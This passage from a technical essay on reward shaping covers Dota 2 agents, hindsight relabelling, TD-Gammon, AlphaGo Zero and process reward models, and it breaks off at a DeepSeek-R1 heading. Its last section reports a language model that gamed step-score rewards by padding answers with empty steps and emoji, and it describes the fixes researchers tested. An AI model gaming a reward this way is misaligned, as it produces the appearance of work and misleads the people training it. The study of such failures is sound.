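Learning only from wins and losses is slow even for an agent that wins half its games. Suppose that landing the killing blow on one particular creep raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%. An algorithm that compares results would need about 20,000 games with the blow and 20,000 without it to tell this difference from chance. OpenAI's shaped reward gave the agent about 0.4 for such a blow immediately. In practice, learning from results is faster than this example suggests, because a value estimator can learn to predict the winner from the state of the game and so give the agent earlier feedback.

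The 2019 paper adds a small experiment with five heroes on each side. An agent that learned only from wins and losses reached a rating of 155, so it consistently beat the scripted agent. It needed much more experience than a shaped agent, however. It played worse early in a game but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. Berner and colleagues found this surprising.

Training on the outcome alone also required a different discount factor. The shaped agent used γ = 0.9993, which at the start of a 20,000-step game reduces the value of the final win to less than a millionth. The outcome-only agent used γ = 0.99996, which preserves 45% of that value. A designer who removes the shaping terms but keeps the old discount factor may therefore give the agent almost no reward signal for playing the opening well.

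These experiments show that outcome-only training can work in Dota 2, but they give only a rough estimate of how much worse it is than training with a shaped reward, because the one-against-one ratings don't come from a matched pair of runs. The agent rated 90 was the best agent from a long project that had improved its inputs, algorithms and scale. The agent rated 70 came from one experiment on 4,500 processor cores and 16 graphics processors, at a time when the five-a-side system was using 128,000 cores and 256 graphics processors. OpenAI doesn't say whether the weaker agent was still improving when training stopped, so the gap might have closed with more time. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the 20-point gap, since four shaped five-a-side runs with identical settings differed by only about 2 points, though runs that depend on rare discoveries may vary more.

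*Support2Sim* (2026) reports a cleaner test on a simulated robot arm, in which only the reward changes. Both versions start from random networks and use the same algorithm and settings. One receives a reward that rises as the arm approaches, grasps, lifts, carries and releases an object, and the other receives 1 if the task is complete at the last step and 0 otherwise.

### Creep blocking

OpenAI also found that a shaping reward for creep blocking was unnecessary. In creep blocking, a hero walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down, so that they meet the enemy closer to home, where the hero is safer. OpenAI taught this to the one-against-one agent with a special reward. Later, a two-against-two agent that a team member left training while on holiday learned creep blocking without that reward. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reports that the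 newer agents also learned it without a special reward.

Longer training is the obvious explanation, but the change of game could also explain the result, since nobody trained the one-against-one agent for equally long without the special reward. The case shows that a designer can mistake a skill that takes a long time to learn for one that needs its own reward. It provides little evidence about learning from wins and losses alone, because OpenAI doesn't say that it removed the other shaping terms.

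### Opponents that improve with the agent

An untrained Dota 2 agent would lose every game against a champion and learn nothing from the results. Against a copy of itself, it wins about half the time, which is the main reason a win-or-lose reward is less sparse than it looks. The opponent also gets better at the same rate as the agent, so the task becomes harder only as the agent improves.

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. OpenAI's agents played 80% of their games against the current version and 20% against older ones. Without the older opponents, an agent may learn to beat only its latest copy and forget how to handle other styles of play. The system chose an old version less often once the current one had beaten it repeatedly.

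Self-play requires a competitive task and untrained agents that can reach a win or a loss. Bansal and colleagues' humanoid wrestlers could not do this without some reward shaping at the start of training.

### Turning failures into successes at other goals

A robot that pushes a box to the wrong place has still shown how to push a box to that place. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) uses this idea in the relabelling method mentioned earlier. The policy takes the state and the goal as input, so one network can learn to reach many goals. After each episode, the algorithm stores every step twice, once with the original goal and once with the box's final position as the goal.

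A simple test uses a row of n switches. Each action flips one switch, and the agent gets a reward of −1 per step until the row matches a target pattern. Suppose the row starts at 0000 and the target is 1101. If the agent flips the second and third switches, the row ends at 0110.

| Step | Reward for the target 1101 | Reward for the relabelled target 0110 |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 to 0100 | −1 | −1 |
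| 0100 to 0110 | −1 | 0 |

Under the real target, the agent receives two identical rewards and has nothing to learn from, but the relabelled target shows that flipping the third switch was right when only that switch differed from the target. From many such examples, a network can learn to flip whichever switches are wrong, even for a target it has never reached. DQN alone solved the task only up to 13 switches, which have 8,192 patterns, while DQN with relabelling solved it with 50 switches, which have about 10¹⁵ patterns.

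Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up a box, with a reward that depended only on whether the object was in the right place. The agents learned these tasks only with relabelling. They also did better with this plain reward than with shaped rewards. The researchers take this as a sign that shaping is hard in practice and often compromises on the result the designer cares about. For example, a clumsy robot's early pushes mostly move the box the wrong way, so a reward based on distance may teach it to leave the box alone. In the switch task, however, a shaped reward based on the number of wrong switches also works.

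Relabelling can only use results that the agent produces. In the pick-up task, the target was in the air, but an untrained arm only knocked the box around the table, so every relabelled goal was on the table too. Andrychowicz and colleagues at first had to start half the episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that they could stop doing this if some of the real targets were on the table and others in the air.

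The method also requires outcomes that make sense as goals, and a lost game of Dota 2 isn't a successful attempt at anything the designer wants.

### Varied starting states

Easier starting states can also help an agent learn a skill it has come to avoid. Dota 2 has a powerful neutral monster called Roshan, which defeats weak heroes. OpenAI's agents lost to it early in training and learned to avoid it, even after they had become strong enough to win. The team solved this by randomizing Roshan's health in each training game. In some games its health was so low that even weak agents could kill it and learn the value of doing so.

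Variety in training can also make the finished policy more reliable. In March 2017, OpenAI's one-against-one agent could beat scripted opponents but not people. It began to beat people after the team randomised the units' speed, health and starting level during training.

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to robots that handle objects. Its method, OmniReset, starts simulated episodes from a wide range of arrangements of robot and object. If the task is to put a peg in a hole, the peg might start on the table, badly gripped, or already halfway in. The researchers used the same algorithm settings for every task, with very little reward engineering and no human demonstrations or planned sequence of lessons. They report that ordinary training stops benefiting from more computing power when it keeps returning to the same few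 situations, while their method continued to improve.

The trained policies also worked on real robots without further training, and retried after mistakes. But the researchers describe the success rates on real robots only as "non-trivial", so a large gain in simulation may shrink on real hardware.

### Cheaper experience

Current simulators are fast enough for random search to quickly find some rewards that used to count as rare. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs 8,192 copies of a simulated robot arm in parallel, at a total of about 185,000 steps per second. At that rate, random search would find its first success in the twenty-choice task after about 11 seconds, though a forty-choice task would still take about four and a half months.

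Demonstrations can supply the successes that random search would take too long to find. *Learning Loco-Manipulation From SMPC Demonstrations With Sparse Offline-to-Online RL* (2026) trains robots to move around and handle objects with a sparse reward, which takes 20 to 90 minutes on a single RTX 5090 graphics card. The demonstrations come from a conventional planning program rather than a person, and that program must already be able to do the task. The robots also rely on a separately trained lower-level policy, so the training time leaves out some of the work required. The reward includes a small penalty on the size of the robot's actions, so it doesn't depend on the outcome alone.

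### Deeper networks

A larger network can sometimes learn from a sparse reward when a smaller one cannot. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach goals without shaping or demonstrations, and varied the number of layers in their networks. Most earlier work had used two to five layers.

The contrastive reinforcement learning algorithm gives a network a state, an action and a batch of 512 candidate states. Only one candidate came later in the same episode, and the network learns to score it above the others, which came from different episodes. The policy then chooses the actions that score highest for the goal it has to reach. As with relabelling, any state the agent reaches can serve as a goal, so the network can learn from every episode.

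The table gives the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spent close to its goal.

| Task | Score with 4 layers | Score with 64 layers | Training time with 4 layers | Training time with 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm pushing an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 | 10.0 hours | 19.5 hours |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 61 | 441 | 2.1 hours | 11.7 hours |
| Humanoid in the open | 13 | 649 | 1.5 hours | 11.0 hours |
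| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 | 8.7 hours | 46.7 hours |
| Humanoid in a large maze | 0.06 | 59 | 12.5 hours | 50.3 hours |

Each run used 100 to 400 million steps from 512 parallel simulations. Scores often jumped at a particular network depth instead of rising smoothly. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself at the goal, while with 16 it walked there. In the U-shaped maze, a 256-layer network learned to vault over the wall.

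The deeper networks did better partly because they learned a better measure of progress. In a maze where the four-legged robot had to start by moving away from the goal, the 4-layer network gave high scores to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even when a wall was in the way. A designer who rewards straight-line distance to the goal makes the same mistake. The 64-layer network's scores followed the open path.

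Soft Actor-Critic gained nothing from more than four layers, with or without relabelling. It also trained much faster than the 64-layer contrastive network on some tasks. When the humanoid was in open space, Soft Actor-Critic reached its final performance in half an hour, while the contrastive network took 6.4 hours to surpass it. In the two humanoid mazes, the contrastive network never surpassed Soft Actor-Critic's final performance.

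A deep network can't make up for poor exploration. Wang and colleagues let one network collect all the experience while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the collector had only 4 layers, both learners did badly because the experience it collected covered too little of the task. A bigger network is therefore unlikely to help an agent that has never come near the goal.

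### When outcome-only training is affordable

None of these substitutes has made shaping obsolete. According to *RARM* (2026), long robot tasks with sparse rewards still force designers to use task-specific shaping. The successful cases share four properties, which a designer can check for before leaving shaping out.

An agent trained only on the final outcome needs some early successes to learn from. Self-play provides them in games, relabelling provides them for goals the agent can reach by accident, and demonstrations provide them where neither works. Equal opponents weren't enough for the wrestling humanoids, because they couldn't yet stand. The simplest check is to count successes under random play, as Vasan and colleagues did, with any such aid in place. For example, a robot that fails the check from its normal start may pass easily if some episodes start with the box in its gripper.

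Each harder version of a task must also be close enough to what the agent can already do that it sometimes succeeds. An agent can succeed hundreds of times at the easiest version and still be unable to learn the hard one. The arm in the pick-up task had many relabelled successes on the table but didn't learn to lift from them. There was a similar gap with Roshan, since beginners always lost and stronger agents no longer tried. A designer can look for such gaps by recording the success rate separately for each starting state or goal. If some rates are near 100%, the others are near zero and none are in between, more training on the same mixture probably won't help much.

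Training on the final outcome alone is practical only when a large amount of experience can be generated with little time and computing. Berner and colleagues retrained their five-a-side system from scratch in two months, using 150 petaflop/s-days of computing. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ calculations per second for a day.) If training on wins alone took ten times as long, as it did in the one-against-one game, the same run would take 20 months and 1,500 petaflop/s-days, about twice what the whole original system used. The factor of ten comes from an easier game, so the true figures could be quite different, but the estimate shows why a company with a match scheduled for August would keep its shaped reward.

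Real robots are harder to train this way, because nobody can run 8,192 of them at once. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) trains robots in the real world and notes that a success-or-failure signal gives them little guidance for exploration, so it adds potential-based shaping. Vasan and colleagues' four real robots, however, learned from a plain reward in a few hours. Their untrained policies already reached the goal fairly often. The amount of experience a designer can collect therefore matters less when early success is common.

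The outcome measure has to be right, because the agent has no other training signal. Dota 2 suits this approach unusually well, since the rules of the game define who won. Wang and colleagues' humanoids were rewarded for being close to the goal, so a robot that threw itself at the goal and collapsed there could score as well as one that walked. That does no harm in a simulation, but the designer of a real robot would have to include staying upright in the definition of success. This requirement isn't shaping, because standing at the end is part of the desired outcome, but it makes the reward rarer and the first success harder to find.

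## Using and removing engineered features and scripted behaviour

The Dota 2 agents that learned only from wins and losses still received positions and health as numbers from the game's software, and human-written code made some of their choices. Unlike a shaping term, such features and scripts do not change the objective. For example, a football-playing agent that receives its distance to the ball as an input gains no reward by reducing that distance unless this helps it score.

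### What a feature saves and what it can hide

In backgammon, two players roll dice to move their checkers in opposite directions along 24 points, and the first to take all their checkers off the board wins. If a checker is alone on a point, an opponent who lands there sends it back to the far end. When an enemy checker is six points away with nothing blocking it, 17 of the 36 possible rolls allow it to hit the lone checker. Of these, 11 contain a six and the other 6 combine smaller moves.

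A few lines of code can calculate this 47% risk and pass it to the network. Without the feature, the network has to learn from the results of many games how the risk depends on the distance and the arrangement of blocking checkers.

If the designer supplies only this risk and leaves out the checkers' locations, two positions with a 47% risk look identical, even if a hit would set the player back three steps in one and 18 in the other. Supplying both avoids the problem. Matthews (2006) compared a simple encoding of the board, a set of derived features and a combination of the two in backgammon and three other dice games. The combination allowed stronger players to develop.

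A feature can also encode a designer's mistaken judgement. For instance, a score for the strength of a row of blocking checkers depends on the designer's opinion of what makes a row strong. A network that also receives the checkers' locations can learn to discount a bad score, but this takes extra training.

### Backgammon with and without expert features

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon program trained both with and without hand-engineered features. Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, had learned from recorded expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. TD-Gammon instead learned by playing itself, with a reward only for the result. Its network estimated how the game would end from each position, and the program chose the move with the best estimate. After every move, the algorithm adjusted the earlier estimates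 towards the new one, and at the end of the game it adjusted them towards the actual result.

In the first experiments, the network received only the number of checkers at each location. Even this "raw" input needed some design. *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter in a draft of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes it as 198 numbers. Eight numbers, four per colour, described each of the 24 points, and the other six recorded captured checkers, finished checkers and whose turn it was.

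One of the four numbers indicated a lone checker, and another indicated two or more. They were usefully separate because a lone checker is vulnerable and a pair is safe. If the input were a single count multiplied by a fixed weight, a pair would always be rated twice as good or twice as bad as a lone checker. With separate inputs, the network can give a lone checker a negative weight and a pair a positive one. Tesauro found that the network learned simple weighted sums of this kind first, and that with these alone it played better than a typical human beginner.

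The untrained network played at random, and its games could last several thousand moves, compared with 50 to 60 in normal play. The games still ended because checkers move backwards only when the opponent hits them. The best network with raw input became about as strong as Neurogammon. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's expert features, such as the strength of a blockade and the chance of being hit, and called the result TD-Gammon 1.0. The table combines his account with the textbook's figures. Negative scores mean TD-Gammon lost points overall to its human opponents.

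| Version | Input | Training games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Checkers only | 200,000 (Tesauro) or 300,000 (textbook) | About equal to Neurogammon |
| 1.0 | Checkers and expert features | 300,000 | −13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 | The same, with a search of the opponent's replies | 800,000 | −7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 | The same as 2.0 | 1,500,000 | −1 point in 40 games |
| 3.0 | The same, with a deeper search | 1,500,000 | +6 points in 20 games |

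The improvement from TD-Gammon 0.0 to 1.0 is the best evidence that the features helped, since both versions had a similar amount of training and version 1.0 clearly beat all earlier programs. However, according to the textbook, version 1.0 also had 80 hidden units (the nodes between input and output) instead of 40. Tesauro found that larger networks also played better on raw input, so some of the improvement may come from the network's size.

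The later versions added more training and a search through possible replies, so their results don't isolate the effect of the features either. The matches were also short. If every game were worth one point, the net score of a 40-game match between equal players would have a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3 points, from luck alone. Doubled stakes make the real spread larger.

TD-Gammon departed from expert opinion even though it used expert features. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by moving a lone checker to an exposed but valuable point. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, and after some tournament successes almost all the best players adopted it. The features described the position, but the network learned how much weight to give each one from the results of its games. A program trained to copy the experts' moves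 would have learned to prefer the older opening.

Backgammon was unusually well suited to this method. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver report that several attempts to repeat the success in Othello, Go and chess had been disappointing. The advantages they list for backgammon include its speed of play and the fact that small changes in a position usually change its value only slightly. Tesauro also expected raw input to be less useful in chess and Go, where the value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it.

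Two later projects built in more knowledge. Thill, Bagheri and colleagues report in *Temporal Difference Learning with Eligibility Traces for the Game Connect Four* that their successful system needed a very rich set of features, with more than half a million weights, and several million training games. *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* describes a network whose structure reflected the symmetries of the board, so it didn't have to learn the same pattern separately in every corner.

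### Hand-made features for Atari games

DQN attracted attention in 2015 by learning to play dozens of Atari games from the screen image. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2016) asked how much of this success required a deep network. They wrote features that record which coloured shapes are on the screen, how far apart they are, and how these distances change over a few frames. In a tennis-like game, such features can capture where the ball is relative to the bat and which way it is moving.

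A learner that only took a weighted sum of these features scored competitively with the original DQN. Later deep networks scored far higher, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. It does suggest that part of DQN's early advantage came from its network's structure, which was also well suited to detecting shapes wherever they appeared.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Its network received 48 planes, each a 19-by-19 grid of numbers covering the board. Some showed the stones, and others held calculated features, such as how many stones a move would capture. Two planes showed whether a "ladder" would work. A ladder is a chase in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group of stones, and it can run across the whole board. AlphaGo learned first from millions of moves by human experts and then from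 self-play.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, whose input had only 17 planes. Eight showed one player's stones in the current position and the seven before it, eight showed the opponent's, and one showed whose turn it was. The earlier positions were necessary because the rules forbid some repetitions, so the current stones alone don't determine which moves are legal. In total, the input was 17 × 361 = 6,137 zeros and ones.

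| | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 48 planes, including calculated features | 17 planes, showing stones and turn |
| Start of training | Human expert moves | Random play |
| Network | One for choosing moves and another for predicting the winner | One for both |
| Judging positions during search | Network and fast simulated games | Network only |
| Result | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | Beat the 2016 version 100–0 |

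AlphaGo Zero reached this level after three days and about five million games of self-play. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh as saying the result suggests that programs based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. But the score doesn't measure how much the old features held AlphaGo back, because DeepMind changed the search, the network and the training data at the same time.

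Silver and colleagues tested the network changes separately by training different designs on the same set of games. Switching to a residual network, a newer design, raised playing strength by more than 600 Elo points. Using one network for both jobs added about another 600. A 600-point advantage corresponds to winning about 97% of games, and a 1,200-point advantage to about 99.9%. If the two gains added up, they could explain the 100–0 score almost by themselves.

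In a second comparison, a network of the same design learned from human games instead of self-play. It was better at predicting professional moves, but the self-play network beat it within a day of training. This is evidence against relying on human games alone, but it doesn't show whether engineered features help, since neither network had them.

The closest test of human knowledge in general was a match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version that used the newer network and search but kept the old features, the fast simulated games and the initial training on human data. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89–11. The two programs differed in at least three ways besides the length of training, so removing the features may have helped, made no difference or slightly hurt.

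The old features had supplied information about ladders, but AlphaGo Zero had to learn to handle them through training. It did so surprisingly late, although human beginners learn them early. KataGo, the program Wu (2019) describes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, also learned from self-play but received ladders and other calculated features as extra inputs. Wu estimated that without these inputs it would have needed about one and a half times as much computing to reach the same strength. In Go, then, features seem to be unnecessary with enough training but still useful when computing is scarce.

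### The inputs of OpenAI Five

The Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, received about 16,000 numbers at each step, compared with about 6,000 for Go. Berner and colleagues used this numerical input instead of the screen image because they wanted to study strategy, not vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have taken many times more computing power.

Most of the numbers described individual units, such as their position, health, speed and recent attacks. A few were calculations designed by people. A script estimated facts that a player can't see directly but can work out, such as how long ago a unit last attacked.

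The input had room for 189 units, with 87 for each team and 15 neutral ones. If more units of one kind were visible than the input could hold, as could happen in a crowded fight, the agent received information only about those closest to its own heroes. The input also left out small details that a human player could find.

However, the agent received all at once information that a human has to gather by clicking through menus and moving around the map. The team took care to include only information available to human players, and in August 2018 it removed some inputs it labelled "cheating". Berner and colleagues don't think the remaining differences distort the comparison with people, but they didn't test this by training an agent on the screen image.

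Some systems give extra information only to the value estimator, which helps during training but doesn't choose the moves. DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar gave its value estimator information about parts of the game that were hidden from the policy. Berner and colleagues note that this improved AlphaStar's training. Designers don't have to remove such a feature, because the finished policy doesn't depend on it.

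### Scripted shopping, deliveries and team selection

Scripts controlled four parts of OpenAI Five's play to the end:

- the order in which heroes improved their abilities
- which items they bought
- which items they kept ready for use
- the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes.

The script followed a fixed list when buying lasting items. In training, it randomly removed items from the list and added others that people often buy for that hero, so the agent learned to play with and against different equipment even though it couldn't choose its own.

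Some scripts also used the network's predictions. The shopping script used its prediction of which hero would end the game with the fewest resources to decide who should buy the items that the whole team shares. Another program chose heroes competently before each match, without OpenAI having to train an agent to select teams. The program looked up the network's predicted chance of winning for all 4,900,896 pairs of teams, then made the choice that would leave the best outcome if the opponent replied as well as possible.

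Berner and colleagues expected that replacing the remaining scripts would improve the agent's play further. They left the scripts in place because the system was already beating the best human players, and because each replacement took engineering work and could destabilise training. If the agent used a new action badly at first, it might quickly learn never to use it, just as it had learned to avoid Roshan.

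Some scripts should stay even if the agent could learn to do without them. İpek, Mutlu and colleagues (2008) used reinforcement learning to schedule a computer's memory requests. Hand-written rules blocked every command that would violate the memory's timing limits, so the agent could explore without corrupting data. In simulation, their scheduler improved performance by 19% on average over the best standard one. They also used simulations to choose the agent's six input features from a longer list.

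### Handing over the buyback action

In Dota 2, a dead hero normally has to wait to return to the game, but the player can pay gold to bring it back immediately, which is called buyback. A script originally controlled buyback, but in December 2018 OpenAI gave control of it to the policy.

When the team tried to make the change all at once, the policy used buyback worse than the script had. Because the agent was playing copies of itself, its teammates and opponents misused buyback too, and it adapted its whole strategy to such games. Its overall skill fell significantly. Berner and colleagues thought it would probably recover, but only after repeating a large amount of earlier training.

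They instead gradually raised the share of training games in which the policy controlled buyback from 0% to 100%. When only 10% of games use the learned decision, for example, the other 90% still reward strategies that work when everyone uses buyback sensibly. If the agent's skill rating fell during the change, the team went back and tried again more slowly. This resembles annealing a shaping term, except that the designer changes how often the policy decides instead of how much a reward counts.

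The system's rating rose faster around the time of the handover, but this doesn't measure the benefit of learned buyback. OpenAI moved to a new version of the game the same month, and it calculated the ratings under the final rules, which put older versions of the agent at a disadvantage.

### Adding and removing inputs without retraining

OpenAI changed its agent's inputs many times during ten months of training, using a set of techniques it called surgery. A small example shows how they work. Suppose one unit in the network calculates

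y = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5

To add an input x₃, the designer gives it a weight of zero:

y = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0 × x₃ + 0.5

The output is the same as before, so the agent loses no skill. If x₃ is useful, training moves its weight away from zero. A random starting weight would add noise to the rest of the network and could destroy what the network had learned.

Removing an input is harder. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the original formula gives y = −0.5. Deleting x₂ changes y to 2.5, along with every later calculation that uses y. Berner and colleagues' tools didn't support removing inputs, so obsolete inputs stayed in the network as constants. If x₂ would always be 3 in the current version of the game, fixing it at 3 keeps y at −0.5.

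In a simple sum like this, the designer could also add the constant to the fixed number at the end, which gives y = 2x₁ − 2.5, and then delete x₂ without changing y. But neither method preserves the behaviour of an agent that still relies on a changing input. If x₂ varies between 0 and 6, fixing it at 3 makes y wrong by up to 3. In that case, the designer can train a new network without the input to imitate the old one before going back to reinforcement learning. Berner and colleagues mention imitation as an alternative to surgery and cite OpenAI's Rubik's Cube robot hand as a project that used it successfully.

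They also set the learning rate to zero for the first several hours after each surgery. The agent collected games but did not change during this time, which let the optimiser's internal averages adjust to the new network.

### Restarting from scratch

Surgery preserved the agent's skill, along with any effects of its training on earlier versions of the game, inputs and network. To check whether those effects had held the agent back, OpenAI trained a second system, Rerun, from random weights, using only the final versions.

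| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | 10 months | 2 months |
| Computing, in petaflop/s-days | 770 | 150 |
| Major surgeries | More than 20 | None |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five |

Rerun needed about 20% of the original system's computing and became much stronger. It was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it, whereas the original had stopped improving at a lower level. Repeated surgery may have left the original with behaviours or internal settings that further training couldn't easily correct.

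The comparison favours Rerun, because it benefited from ten months of lessons about inputs and training settings. At Rerun's rate, restarting after each of the twenty major changes would have taken 40 months and about 3,000 petaflop/s-days. But the 770 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI used would have been enough for about five complete restarts. A team can therefore use surgery while the design is changing every week or two, then restart once it is stable.

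Rerun isn't evidence about learning without human knowledge. It kept the supplied inputs, the scripts and the shaped reward, and only started training again.

### The "Bitter Lesson" and its critics

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton argues that building human knowledge into AI systems usually helps in the short term but leads to a plateau and can hold back later progress. He thinks large advances come from general methods that improve with more computing power, above all search and learning. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

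AlphaGo Zero supports the claim that hand-engineered knowledge becomes unnecessary, but the evidence that such knowledge holds back progress is weaker. TD-Gammon overturned expert opinion while using expert features, and KataGo learned faster with them. Scripted behaviour may have limited OpenAI Five, but OpenAI never trained a version without it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human knowledge often moves to another part of the system instead of disappearing. He pointed to convolutional networks, whose human-designed structure lets them recognise an object wherever it appears in an image. AlphaGo Zero used a convolutional network too, and it had the exact rules of Go, which it needed for its search.

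In his essay, Sutton accepts convolution as one of the few built-in ideas that modern vision systems retain, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as human knowledge. He objects mainly to help like a ladder feature, which supplies an answer that the agent could have learned. A convolutional network instead makes many different answers easier to learn. But a designer still needs some knowledge of the task to choose a general structure that suits it.

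Recent work supports both sides of the debate over hand-engineering. The 64-layer networks that Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested in 2025 learned the open path through a maze, so a larger network replaced a feature that a designer might otherwise have written. OmniReset (2026) needed very little reward engineering, but people still had to build the simulator and choose the range of starting positions.

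Human examples are also a form of built-in knowledge. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving mathematical theorems. It started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. They expect experience of this kind to become much more important than human data. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same year, Sutton questioned whether large language models are a good example of his "bitter lesson", because although they use enormous computing power, they learn mostly from human text.

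A designer with a deadline needs to know how long cheaper computing would take to replace a particular feature. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a feature that cuts the training bill by a factor of 1.5, roughly as in KataGo, saves as much as waiting 14 months. If supplying numbers instead of images cuts the bill by a factor of 30, the equivalent wait is almost ten years. Cheaper computing helps much less when the agent must learn on a physical robot.

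## Shaped rewards in training language models

Like AlphaProof, most language models learn from human text before reinforcement learning begins. A model that already gets some answers right can learn from the reward for those answers, so it needs shaping less than a robot that starts with random movements. Designers have still tried adding rewards for partial success, tidy formatting, length and individual steps of reasoning.

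*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the language model as the policy. The state is the question plus the part of the answer written so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The task reward usually comes from a check at the end, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is right or whether a program passes its tests. In a long answer, the model may choose thousands of tokens before it receives this one reward.

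| Added reward | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 0.5 for code that compiles, even if it fails its tests | The model settles for partial success |
| Format reward | 1 for putting the reasoning between set tags | Tidy but wrong answers |
| Length penalty | −0.01 for every step | The model stops before it has solved the problem |
| Step scores | Up to 1 for every step that looks correct | The model pads its answer with easy steps |

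### Step scores and padding

A process reward model is a second neural network that reads a solution one step at a time and scores how likely each step is to be correct. Such models are good at choosing among finished answers. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having a language model write 1,024 answers to each problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems. A single answer was right 42.4% of the time, a majority vote 57.4%, and the answer rated highest by the paper's process reward model 62.6%.

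In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether step scores also make a good reward. To train their process reward model, they had a language model write solutions and then try eight times to finish each one from every intermediate step. They labelled a step correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. Even a step that adds nothing can be labelled correct this way, because the model can write "Let us continue" and still solve the problem afterwards.

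They used the scores to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an open 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. When they rewarded only correct answers, its accuracy on MATH rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added the step scores to the reward, accuracy was only 11.2% after the first of five passes through the training data, and training got worse after that.

The model had learned to write many short steps, which shrank to single words and even emoji. In one example, the sensible steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98, but the empty step "Step ready" still scored 0.12. In the main training runs, a correct answer was worth 5 and every step score counted in full, so 42 such steps would earn slightly more than a correct answer. A reward that a robot can collect repeatedly by touching a ball has the same fault.

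Gao and colleagues also tried an outcome reward model, which estimates whether the whole answer is right. Accuracy was 30.57% with it and 30.58% without it. They suggest that an estimate of correctness adds nothing when the training program can check the answer itself.

### Capping what padding can earn

The simplest fix is a fixed penalty for each step, but it deters the model from repeating a step only if the penalty is larger than that step's score. If the model can copy a step that scores 0.95, the penalty has to exceed 0.95, and then almost every useful step also lowers the total reward.

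Dividing the total by the number of steps doesn't fully solve the problem either. Three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 average 0.80, but adding five more copies of the last step raises the average to 0.86. Gao and colleagues tested both repairs on correct solutions that they had padded, and with each repair, some padded versions still scored higher than the originals.

They proposed two other repairs. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with 0:

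reward for a step = min(score − η, 0)

The second, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets 0 because the check on the final answer already covers it.

Suppose a solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and η is 0.85. The table shows the total reward for the steps in this solution and in two padded versions.

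| Solution | Sum of scores | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5 | −0.05 | 0.9 |
| With two more steps that score 0.9 | 5.3 | −0.05 | 0.9 |
| With two nonsense steps that score 0.2 | 3.9 | −1.35 | 0.9 |

Under Delta, the scores cancel in pairs, much as in potential-based shaping. The return from any step before the last is that step's own score plus the reward for the final answer, however many steps follow. But the guarantee of potential-based shaping doesn't apply, because the remaining score depends on which step the model writes, so the model can still gain a little by writing steps that the process reward model scores highly.

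Clip has a different weakness. No step can earn more than 0, so a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances to lose reward. Only the reward for a correct answer discourages the model from stopping early.

| Reward | Accuracy when always choosing the likeliest token | Accuracy when sampling tokens at random |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
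| Correct answer and plain step scores, after one pass | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Correct answer and Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Correct answer, Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The repairs clearly prevented the collapse, but it is less certain that the repaired step scores helped. On the 5,000 test problems, the difference between 30.6% and 31.4% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is as large as the difference. Gao and colleagues' comparison of six models provides better evidence of a gain, though a small one for the work of training a second model. With random sampling, all six models did better with both repairs than with the correct-answer reward alone, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. When the models always chose the most likely token, five of the six did better, by less than 0.9 points.

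### What DeepSeek-R1 kept

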